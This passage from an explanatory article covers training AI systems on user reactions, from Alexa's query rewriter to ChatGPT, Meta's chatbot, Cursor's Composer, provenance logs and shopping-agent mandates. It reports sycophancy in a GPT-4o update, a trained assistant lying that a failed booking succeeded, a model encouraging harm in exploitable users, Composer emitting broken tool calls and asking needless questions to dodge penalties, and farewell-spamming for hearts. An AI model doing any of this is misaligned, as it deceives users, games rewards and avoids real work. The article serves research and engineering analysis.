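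The researchers name two other limits. Rare or highly personal requests provide too little evidence for a stable decision. If a popular rewrite suddenly becomes wrong, its long record of success can outweigh the complaints for a long time. They suggest giving recent records more weight but had not yet done so, and relied on faster checks outside the model to block such rewrites.

### What Amazon built next

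Even before the repair, other models had begun to use rewrites from the Markov chain. *Search based Self-Learning Query Rewrite System in Conversational AI* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2021) describes a search engine for rewrites that included them in its index. The original system applied a rewrite only when the request matched exactly, but the search engine could also apply a rewrite for "play the alphabet song" to "do alphabet song". This extends good rewrites to more requests, and could do the same for bad ones. The later system in *Graph Meets LLM* (2023) stored past successful rewrites with the original requests, and its tests included requests that it should leave unchanged.

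Also in 2023, Sun, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to write the new requests itself (*Improving Contextual Query Rewrite for Conversational AI Agents through User-preference Feedback Learning*). After "turn on the guest bedroom light", for example, the model should expand "one hundred percent brightness" into a complete command for that light. It learned partly from its own rewrites, which a second model scored in place of customers. The researchers expected rewriting to stay useful alongside large language models, because running such a model for every request would be slow and expensive.

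Amazon has since replaced much of the system around the rewriter. It introduced Alexa+, "rebuilt from the ground up" around large language models, in February 2025 and opened it to everyone in the United States a year later, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). In a talk automatically transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Luu Tran, one of Alexa's engineers, described how a language model now chooses which specialised program should handle a request. For example, a request to be told if the dog hasn't eaten by noon could go to the program for notifications, reminders or calendars. Alexa+ also occasionally asks customers to confirm their preferences, which could provide evidence that the rewriter never collected because it worked without asking customers.

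Amazon's announcement does not mention query rewriting, and Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether the self-aware model is still in use. But a system that chooses between a reminder and a calendar entry is also interpreting what the customer meant. If Amazon trains on the outcomes, it will face the same attribution problem unless it logs the customer's words separately from the system's choice.

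## Language models trained on users' reactions

Alexa's rewriter could only replace one request with another. A chat or coding model writes the whole answer, and some companies train these models on what users do next, such as pressing thumbs-up, asking again or keeping the code. The model then has many more ways to get a good reaction without doing what the user wanted.

Three kinds of failure can result. Suppose a baker asks an assistant to check her business plan.

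| Failure | In this example | What can give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Misread reaction | She wanted her figures checked, but the assistant corrects the spelling. She writes "thanks anyway" and leaves, and the log counts a success | Someone checks the task itself and finds failures among the logged successes |
| Flattery (sycophancy) | The assistant calls a weak plan excellent, and she gives it a thumbs-up | Ratings rise while independent reviewers see no improvement |
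| Reward hacking | The assistant adds a warm farewell, because answers with farewells have earned more hearts | One narrow behaviour becomes much more common |

Only a misread reaction involves a mistake about what the user meant. The baker liked the flattering answer, so reading her thumbs-up more accurately would not help. In reward hacking, the model raises its score by exploiting how the company calculates it. Flattery can also raise a score, so the categories overlap.

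### Follow-up messages as corrections

A follow-up message can be the clearest evidence of a misreading, because the user may say what went wrong. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers with a full sentence, and the user repeats the instruction. The training method then compares how likely the model finds each word of its answer with and without the complaint:

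signal = log P(word | request and complaint) − log P(word | request)

For example, if the complaint lowers the probability of the surplus words from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes those words less likely next time.

Most follow-ups are not corrections. As *UPSHIFT* (2026) points out, a message may move the task forward, or the user's goal may have changed. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Of the messages after the first in each conversation, about 55% made a new request, 36% revised the old request or commented on the answer, 7% repeated the old request and 2% expressed praise. If a rule counted every message without a complaint as approval, most of the approvals it recorded would therefore be new requests.

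The complaints are also difficult to recognise. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message in 109 conversations by hand and then tested GPT-4o-mini on them. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Jin and colleagues' percentages also come from a language model's labels, so they may be rough.

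Liu and colleagues then trained two small models on conversations in which users had complained. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the criticised answers, using either the original request alone or both the request and the complaint. The results for the WildChat conversations were as follows, where higher scores are better.

| Training data | Vicuna 7B, short questions | Vicuna 7B, long questions | Mistral 7B, short questions | Mistral 7B, long questions |
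|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Answers rewritten from the request alone | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved results on short questions but worsened them on long, detailed ones. On a second set of conversations, it gave Mistral no advantage even on the short questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long questions already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to supply what earlier users left unsaid may follow such instructions less closely. For example, after learning from many users who asked for a labelled axis, a model might label the axis for someone who asked for a bare chart. It would then misread this user even though the earlier users' corrections were accurate. The researchers did not test this explanation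 separately.

Jin and colleagues obtained larger gains by training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer answers rewritten in response to the user's follow-up. The gains depended heavily on filtering out poor rewrites and low-quality examples with the help of a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is. The model gained 23.4 points in a test based on users' histories and 17.7 on standard tests with this filter, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without it.

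The users' messages also contributed less than the total gain suggests. In the main test, another language model judged the original model's answers better than ChatGPT's 32.5% of the time. Training on answers rewritten without the users' follow-up messages raised this to 46.3%, and training on answers rewritten with them raised it to 52.0%. The researchers had replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's, so some complaints may not have fitted the new answers. They also used a fixed set of conversations, so they couldn't observe what happens when a model's own answers provoke the next round of complaints.

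### Thanks for a failed attempt

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran such a cycle with simulated users. A small language model worked in a mock shop by day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. When the judge used the true outcome of each purchase, the model's score on a fixed exam rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

Another judge, a small language model, saw only the request and the user's reaction. In three of its five runs, it mistook polite farewells for approval on the first night. In one case, the model being trained had bought nothing, and the simulated shopper left with "thank you so much for trying to help me!" One to three such farewells lowered the exam score to between 0 and 3 the next day, and it never recovered. In those three runs, the model learned almost entirely from failed attempts. The other two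 runs reached 55 and 57 after two weeks.

Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of farewells and polite complaints for signs of success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge. Four of the five runs that used it scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, while the fifth collapsed after learning from a single farewell. But the stricter judge accepted only about two attempts a day. Although few of the attempts the other four runs learned from had failed, their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, and Kongsilp could not explain the decline.

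Reading the user's tone more accurately cannot help if the user doesn't know the outcome. In a second test, a model handled customer service for an airline and a shop, and the simulated customers could not see the database that showed whether the model had completed their request. The judge correctly recognised their thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted had failed. After 30 days, the larger of the two models tested solved 2% of the airline tasks, down from 25%. When it was trained on true outcomes instead, its score on those tasks rose from 28% to 35%, though its average over all tasks fell.

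These experiments show how misread reactions can ruin a model, but not how often this happens in practice. Kongsilp designed the shoppers' behaviour, and the stricter judge's instructions included an example almost identical to the farewell that had caused the collapse. The models were also tiny by current standards. In the shop, they mostly learned, or lost, the habit of completing a purchase at all.

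### Flattery and the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that, together, these changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

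OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave each reward signal, but an invented example shows how adding users' ratings with a small weight can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher on the main reward alone, but if ratings make up 20% of the total, it scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 and the flattering one scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66.

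The checks before release did not stop the update. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results from users and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, usage data, internal signals and user feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday.

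In its first account, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It later announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and could block a launch over a model's behaviour even if A/B results were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to run a trial phase with volunteers.

The rollback is good evidence that a model can please users in a short test and still behave badly. It is weaker evidence that thumbs data in particular caused the problem, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without the new reward.

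Research from 2026 is mixed on how far people's preferences cause flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings from Claude users. Conversations with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk of undermining the user's own judgement, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the problem mathematically, assuming unlimited data, and treats flattery as present in the preferences themselves. On this account, a reward model that learns those preferences perfectly will still give flattery higher scores.

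But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of open models through training and did not find that preference training was the main cause of their sycophancy. On medical and mathematical questions, preference training reduced one kind of sycophancy in two of the families and raised it by 3.3 percentage points in the third. Agreement with users' opinions increased between the first and final versions of all three, but preference training contributed little or nothing to this. The study did not test live ratings like those OpenAI added, so it doesn't rule them out as a cause.

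*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. In three datasets of human preferences, the answers people preferred were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A team that penalised all agreement would therefore also penalise a model for correctly telling users they are right.

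### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested training Meta's chatbot on the hearts that users can attach to its answers. Only about one answer in 1,000 receives a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version of the chatbot then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

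| | No reward for hearts | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts (helpfulness has 0.7, safety 0.3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The farewells came from the training data, where people tended to leave a heart as they ended a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The strongly trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, including to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many answers with a question such as "How can I help you further?"

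This is reward hacking that began with a misinterpretation. A heart at the end of a conversation may express thanks for the whole exchange, but the training data attached it to the last message. Alexa's system made a similar mistake when it credited the outcome of a session to the wrong request.

Han and colleagues had good reason to trust their reward model beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts. A score that predicts users' reactions well can become a poor guide once a model trains on it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. In this case, hearts kept rising while helpfulness fell, so a team that tracked only hearts would have preferred the worst version.

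### Manipulation in simulated conversations

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied more harmful strategies in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Researchers could hardly try these strategies on real people, so the team trained Llama 3 8B over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Like Kongsilp's customers, these users rated an outcome they could not check, but here training favoured answers that hid the failure.

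In another setting, users described personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs. The researchers made 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. The trained model encouraged such behaviour in the gameable users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly show this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original in this case.

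Two safeguards had limited success:

- The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. Harmful behaviour fell little, although the model's benchmark scores improved.
- They used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead steered users away from making one, which the filter was less likely to catch.

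These results show what a model can learn when some users reward bad answers. They do not show how many real users would do so, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users gameable. The researchers also describe one of their settings, in which users have good experiences after taking harmful advice, as unrealistic. The experiments are mainly evidence about flattery and reward hacking. They are not evidence that the model misunderstood its users, since it could exploit the gameable 2% only by telling them apart from everyone else.

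### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, trains its programming model, Composer, on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the company could release a new checkpoint (an updated copy of the model) as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for serious regressions before release. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the data come from the version that Cursor is updating. This reduces one source of error, since reactions to an older model may be a poor guide to the current one.

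An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor did not publish the number of users, the underlying rates or the margin of error. The results suggest that programmers were somewhat happier with the new version but, like GitHub's acceptance rates, they don't show whether the code was correct.

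Labels for this kind of training can also misrepresent what a programmer did. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the training of Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model. The reproduction counts a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses the Tab key within ten seconds, and as rejected otherwise. A programmer who reads a long suggestion for twelve seconds before accepting it would be recorded as rejecting it. The reproduction improved the model's scores by 52%, but a language model gave those scores, so they don't show whether the ten-second rule reflects programmers' wishes.

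Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the instructions with which Composer reads files or runs commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. To see why this pays, suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure −1, and the chance of success is p. An honest attempt then earns

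p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, while a discarded example earns 0. Breaking the call is the better choice whenever p is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, so that they no longer offered a way out.

In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because Cursor's reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits dropped sharply until Cursor changed the reward. This behaviour is harder to correct, because a question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. If a company penalises questions too heavily, the model will guess instead, sometimes wrongly. A team could check whether the model now asks more questions about clear requests as well as ambiguous ones, which would suggest that it is avoiding work.

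### Do users expose these failures?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation. They write that a model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, whereas real users with work to do are "less forgiving", so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but in both of their examples the reward did not capture what users wanted.

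Those examples give the claim little support. As long as Cursor was discarding the broken tool calls, users' annoyance at them could not lower the reward. Cursor says it caught the excessive questions "through monitoring", and its post includes a chart of how often Composer edited code. It doesn't say how it discovered the broken calls. Users may have complained about both problems, but Cursor doesn't say that complaints led to either discovery.

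The other live cases are mixed. Meta's users responded to the farewells with more hearts, and the researchers found the problem by reading answers and counting words. At OpenAI, the A/B test missed the flattery, but user feedback helped expose it within two days of full release. Users can therefore reveal a problem that a company's chosen measure misses, if somebody looks at more than that measure.

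Users are most likely to expose a failure that they can see and have a reason to object to, such as code that won't run. A security flaw in working code is hard to see, and few users object when a model praises them. Feedback can also come late. Cursor usually receives a reaction within an hour, but a programmer may need a week to find a subtle bug, and the company could have released 33 more checkpoints by then. Cursor expects slower but clearer feedback as its model takes on longer tasks.

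A team can test the claim on its own data by drawing a random sample of the examples that its training rule counts as successes. Someone who has not seen the users' reactions checks whether each answer fulfilled the request, and the team asks the user if the request is ambiguous. This gives the share of failures among the accepted examples. Kongsilp measured the same share in the mock shop, and over two weeks it predicted the final score better than the number of examples did. The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces little except failures. The first night's data avoid that problem, since all runs began at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that learned from users' reactions, seven accepted a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less.

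## Recording where each training example came from

An audit like the one above can find failures that were logged as successes, but it doesn't explain how that happened. To trace them, a team needs to know what the user typed, how the model interpreted it, what else was on the page and which rule turned the outcome into a training example. Much of this information exists only briefly. The shop usually can't recover the probabilities with which a retired model chose what to show unless it saved them at the time.

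### One complete record

The jacket shop from the earlier example could keep the record below. Its assistant now reads "light jacket" as "pale colour" in 90% of requests and as "low weight" in the other 10%. The customer is invented, and the page shows only three jackets to keep the table short.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "light jacket", 4 May, 19:02 | What did the customer ask for, in her own words? |
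| Clarification | None | Did the assistant ask what she meant, and in what words? |
| Reading | Pale colour, propensity 0.9 | How did the system interpret the request, and how likely was it to do so? |
| Model versions | Assistant 12, ranking 31, reviews 8 | Which models shaped the page? |
| Items shown | 1: cream cotton, 0.90; 2: white denim, 0.72; 3: beige wool, 0.45 | What could she have chosen, and how likely was each item to appear? |
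| Stock | No jackets sold out | Did she settle for a substitute? |
| Actions | Clicked on item 2, bought it at 19:09 | What did she do? |
| Who acted | Customer, on the website | Did a person or a shopping agent choose? |
| Confirmation | Approved the basket, not the reading | What exactly did she confirm? |
| Delivery | Own address, no gift wrapping | Was the jacket probably for her? |
| Later events | Returned on 13 May, "too heavy" | Does anything contradict the label? |
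| First label | "Pale colour", positive, purchase rule 3, 5 May | What did the training data contain, and which rule put it there? |
| Changes | Label withdrawn, return rule 2, 14 May | Who or what has filtered or relabelled the example since? |
| Use | Training of assistant 13, 10 May | Which models have learned from it? |
| Permission | Training allowed, delete her words on 4 August | May the shop still use the record? |

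The figures beside the jackets combine two steps. The assistant reads the request as "pale colour" with probability 0.9 and then shows the white jacket with probability 0.8, so that jacket's overall propensity is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The log should state whether it records the 0.8 or the 0.72, because the two give different results when engineers later use propensities to correct the data. These figures give only the probability that an item appears. A shop that shuffles its lists needs a probability for each item in each position.

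Taken alone, the purchase suggests that "pale colour" was the right reading of "light jacket". The record gives reason to doubt this because it stores those words separately from the reading and links the sale to the return. Alexa's repaired rewriter also depended on keeping the customer's request separate from the system's version of it.

Engineers should add to such a record and never overwrite it. If someone had replaced "pale colour" with "low weight" in May, nobody could later count how often assistant 12 had made this mistake. The record also shows that assistant 13 learned from the sale three days before the jacket came back, so the team knows which model to check. Withdrawing the label is safer than reversing it, because someone who wanted a pale jacket can also find it too heavy.

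The same fields can reveal a pattern across many records. In case 1 of the jacket example, the shop sold 290 pale jackets per 1,000 requests, 90 of them to people who had meant "low weight". Suppose 30% of those 90 buyers return the jacket because of its weight. The team would find 27 such returns, or about 9% of sales, and if that share had jumped when a new version went live, the team would know to check that version first. The other 63 buyers kept their jackets, and their records may look the same as those of satisfied customers, so the shop can find them only by asking.

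### Loops that pass through other systems

The example record lists three model versions because other models besides the assistant also shaped the page. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) distinguishes direct feedback loops, like the jacket shop's, from hidden ones, in which two systems influence each other through the world. In one of its examples, one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews. If engineers improve one system, users click differently on both products and reviews, and the other system learns from the effects of a change that its own engineers did not make. The two systems can even belong to different companies, as with two investment firms whose trading models react to each other's trades.

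A hidden feedback loop can contaminate even the customer's own words. Suppose the jacket shop's advertising system also uses the assistant's readings. Given the reading "pale colour", it shows the customer cream jackets for a week, and she then searches for "cream jacket". Her search looks like independent evidence of her taste. An engineer could discover the connection only if the log also recorded the advertisements she saw and the reading that triggered them.

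Sculley and colleagues call such unrecorded users of a model's output "undeclared consumers" and recommend access controls to prevent them. For direct loops, they suggest adding some randomisation or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. Their paper is about the effort of maintaining machine-learning systems, so it explains why a team should track these connections but does not provide a log format or measure how common the loops are.

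### Provenance standards

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published PROV, a general format for describing the history of data. PROV describes this history in terms of entities (such as a request or a label), activities (such as interpreting the request) and agents (any person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened).

In the jacket record, the activity is interpreting the request. It used the customer's words and generated the reading "pale colour", and assistant 12 was the responsible agent. If a shopping agent had placed the order, PROV could record that the agent acted on the customer's behalf. PROV covers the chain of changes well, since a corrected label can point back to the one it came from.

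PROV does not require anyone to record the jackets that the customer ignored, and it has no standard field for a propensity. A team can add both as custom attributes, but another company's software may not be able to interpret them. A PROV history can also be complete and accurate even when an assistant misread the customer. It would correctly show that assistant 12 generated "pale colour", but not whether the customer meant it.

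Newer standards mostly describe whole datasets. The *Data Provenance Standards* (2024) of the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, cover who issued a dataset, when and how the data was produced, and what licences and consent apply. These fields help a company decide whether it may use a dataset. The jacket shop could use them to record that its data came from customer transactions between January and April, but not which sales followed a misreading.

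Croissant, a format that the engineering consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset's contents in more detail. It covers the files and the fields within them, and an extension covers how people collected and labelled the data. The shop could therefore use Croissant to record that a model filled in the "reading" column. But the shop still decides which columns to keep, and exposure is easy to omit because nobody needs it to complete a sale.

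A team can use PROV for the history of each example and a dataset standard for licences and consent. It must still add its own fields for the separate reading, the exposure and the propensities, which matter most for finding contamination.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

"Who acted" and "Confirmation" are harder to fill in when a shopping agent places the order. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in 2025, partly solves this with mandates, which are digitally signed authorisations that a merchant can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has one mandate for the goods and another for the payment.

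The agent works out what the user wants, then writes the contents of the mandates. A "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code rather than a language model, shows the mandates to the user for approval. Finally, the merchant's software checks the mandate for the goods against the order. The specification's scope excludes the first step, working out what the user wants.

Version 0.2 of AP2 lets the user give approval at either of two moments. In direct mode, the user sees the final basket and approves it. In autonomous mode, the user approves constraints in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent later assembles a basket and signs it with its own key. AP2's *Glossary* calls a mandate "open" while it contains only constraints and "closed" once it applies to a particular action. The merchant receives a closed mandate in both modes, but in autonomous mode it also has to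 check that the basket meets the constraints.

Version 0.1 had an Intent Mandate for purchases made while the user was absent. Besides the conditions, the mandate could include a "prompt playback", the agent's understanding of the request in plain language. The main specification of version 0.2 does not mention a playback.

| | Final basket | Constraints in advance | Intent Mandate with playback |
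|---|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | Exact items and price | Conditions for a later purchase | Conditions and the agent's summary of the request |
| Who settles on the item | The user accepts or refuses it | The agent, later | The agent, later |
| What the approval supports | She accepted this jacket at this price | She accepted these conditions | She accepted the conditions and the summary |
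| Misreading she could notice | One visible in the basket | One visible in the conditions | One visible in the summary |

Advance approval is weaker evidence about any particular product than approval of a final basket. If twelve jackets meet the user's constraints and the agent buys one, the advance approval is evidence about all twelve, and the choice among them reflects the agent's own habits. If the user approves a final basket containing that jacket, the approval is evidence about that jacket, although the user may never have seen the other eleven.

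In both modes, the agent can misread the request before the user signs. AP2 requires every type of constraint to have a defined format and a checking procedure, so "light" cannot be a constraint until somebody turns it into a weight limit or a list of colours. Suppose the agent writes "colour: cream, white or beige; price: up to $120". The user, who meant low weight, glances at the price and approves. The agent then buys a cream jacket for $110, which passes every check. The signature is good evidence of what the user approved, but it doesn't show that the agent understood the request.

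A playback gives her a better chance to object, depending on how the agent words it. "You want a jacket in a pale colour" would alert her, but she would probably sign "You want a light jacket", which repeats the ambiguity. A shop that receives a playback should store it as the agent's reading, in a separate field from the customer's words. The shop may never receive the customer's words, because version 0.1 aims to protect the content of users' prompts.

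Under version 0.1, a merchant that is unsure what the user wants can also require the user to return and choose among products or answer a question. In AP2's example, a customer has asked an agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. Three kinds of seat fit the request, so the merchant asks the customer to pick. The jacket shop could ask about colour and weight in the same way and log an interpretation that the customer had confirmed. But the ticket merchant could also sell the cheapest tickets that fit without asking, and under version 0.1 merchants are expected to weigh the risk of losing a sale against the risk of returns.

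AP2's designers wanted evidence for payment disputes rather than labels for training data. In one of their scenarios, an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the basket anyway. The signed basket helps the merchant show that the user agreed to the purchase. If the merchant also used it as training evidence that the user wanted blue shoes, it would teach its model the agent's mistake. Version 0.1 presents signed intent as directly addressing the risk of misinterpretation. Signed intent does address that risk when an agent departs from the signed instructions, but not when the instructions were already wrong.

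A shop that accepts these mandates should save some details that a payment system might discard:

- Whose key signed the mandate. Version 0.2 lets merchants trust mandates signed by approved companies that provide agents, so a valid signature doesn't always come from the user's own key.
- Rejected baskets. The merchant has to return a receipt whether it accepts or rejects a mandate, and a rejection can show where an agent broke its own constraints.
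- Whether the constraints are complete. To protect privacy, the agent may reveal only those the merchant needs for its check.

The specification leaves the rules for keeping and retrieving mandates to others, so a shop that wants to train on mandates has to set its own retention period.

### Separate profiles for agents at Walmart

A retailer can also separate agents' purchases from customers' own within each customer's account. In *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (21 October 2026), Walmart announced Agent Profiles and a gateway through which agents can connect to its systems. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, customers register each assistant as a separate profile in their account, and its purchases appear apart from their own. They can choose to approve each order or let the agent spend up to a limit,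 such as $100, without asking.

Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* reports that Walmart had started to introduce the profiles by late November. Muse, Meta's shopping agent, was among the first to use the gateway, which etailment's *Walmart* (2026) describes as an invitation-only test. Press reports describe the separation as a way for customers to monitor their agents and don't mention using it in training. A retailer with such profiles could still make the comparisons suggested earlier, such as checking whether customers return agents' purchases more often than their own.

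A single "agent" label would not be enough, because the agent may not have chosen the product. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) quotes a Walmart release stating that Muse passes the customer's shopping list to Walmart, which finds matching products. A sale under Muse's profile could therefore reflect Walmart's ranking, just as a human shopper's purchase can.

When an agent shops for a customer, the shop's log can also make the agent's words look like the customer's. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a "light jacket", meaning a lightweight one, but the agent asks the shop for a "pale jacket" and the shop supplies a cream one. The shop interpreted the request correctly, but the other company's agent had misread the customer, and the shop's log would not show this. Records of agents' purchases therefore need separate entries for who wrote the request, who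 chose the item and who approved it. They should also include the approval setting, because if the agent could spend up to $100 without asking, the customer may not have seen the jacket until it was delivered.

Returns could supply some of the missing evidence. According to UA.News' *Walmart launches Agent Gateway for AI agent shopping*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Walmart's normal return procedure applies when an agent does something the customer did not expect. A shop that listed "the agent misunderstood me" as a return reason could tell these cases from damaged goods and wrong sizes.

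A shop that bans agents may still have their actions in its log. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, and in November 2025 it sued the start-up Perplexity, accusing it of covertly making purchases through its Comet browser. If an agent uses a customer's own login and goes undetected, the shop will record an ordinary purchase. The field for who acted therefore needs three possible values: person, agent and unknown.

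### The duty on feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers to control feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after being put on the market or into service. Under Article 15(4), developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such feedback loops with appropriate measures.

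The Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use. High-risk systems include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and education, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary shopping assistant would not normally qualify, but a program that ranks job applicants and keeps learning from which ones recruiters invite generally would. Its records have the same weakness as the jacket shop's, because recruiters rarely invite people the program ranks at the bottom.

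Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amendment delayed the duty to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems defined by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

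Article 15(4) does not specify how often a system must learn to be covered. The Act's introductory text describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, so a company whose engineers retrain a model once a year and release it by hand might argue that the duty does not apply. Article 10 is harder to avoid because it applies whether or not the system keeps learning. It requires data-governance practices for the training data of high-risk systems, covering the data's origin and preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning. Neither article lists the fields a log must contain. A record like the one in the jacket example would help a company show what it did, but keeping one does not itself reduce a feedback loop.

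### Storage, privacy and missing history

Storing the exposure takes a shop fairly little space. If each item's number, position and propensity take 16 bytes in total, a shop that handles 10 million requests a day and shows 20 items for each would store 3.2 gigabytes a day, or about 1.2 terabytes a year. An assistant that stores 50 kilobytes of conversation per request would need about 180 terabytes a year for the same number of requests.

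A team can save space by keeping every purchase and a random tenth of the other requests. It has to record the sampling rate, because each sampled request stands for ten. It should also avoid deleting sessions just because the shopper took no action. Without records of the jackets people saw and ignored, the team cannot tell an unpopular jacket from one the shop rarely showed.

Privacy is a more serious constraint. The user's original words are the most useful field for finding misreadings, but they can include details about illnesses, debts and relatives. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The chance that old conversations might some day help find contamination is a weak justification for keeping all of them indefinitely.

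Some checks need less personal data than the raw log contains. To spot a gift, a shop can record whether the delivery name differs from the account name, without copying either name into the training data. It can also keep customers' words in a separate database with stricter access and a shorter retention period. If it deletes the words after three months, reviewers should check a random sample before then, because afterwards the reading will be the only remaining description of the request. This review needs a lawful basis, and the sample will leave out people who did not allow this use of their data.

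Good provenance records can also help with privacy. If a customer asks the shop to delete her data, the "Use" field shows which training sets contain her purchase and which models learned from it. Without that field, the shop may delete the original record but leave copies elsewhere.

Old logs are the hardest to repair. If the shop has archived the old model, the catalogue and the inputs it used, engineers can rerun the model to recalculate some propensities, which they should mark as reconstructed. If any of those inputs are missing, the results are estimates and may be unreliable for items the model rarely showed.

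A missing value also needs to be treated differently from a negative one. Suppose a shop introduces agent profiles in November and fills in "person" for every earlier purchase. Some of those buyers were probably agents, but agent purchases would seem to begin in November. An engineer might then mistake an effect of the new record-keeping for a change in behaviour. The correct entry for the earlier purchases is "unknown", and the team can compare results with and without them.

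## Correcting logged data before training

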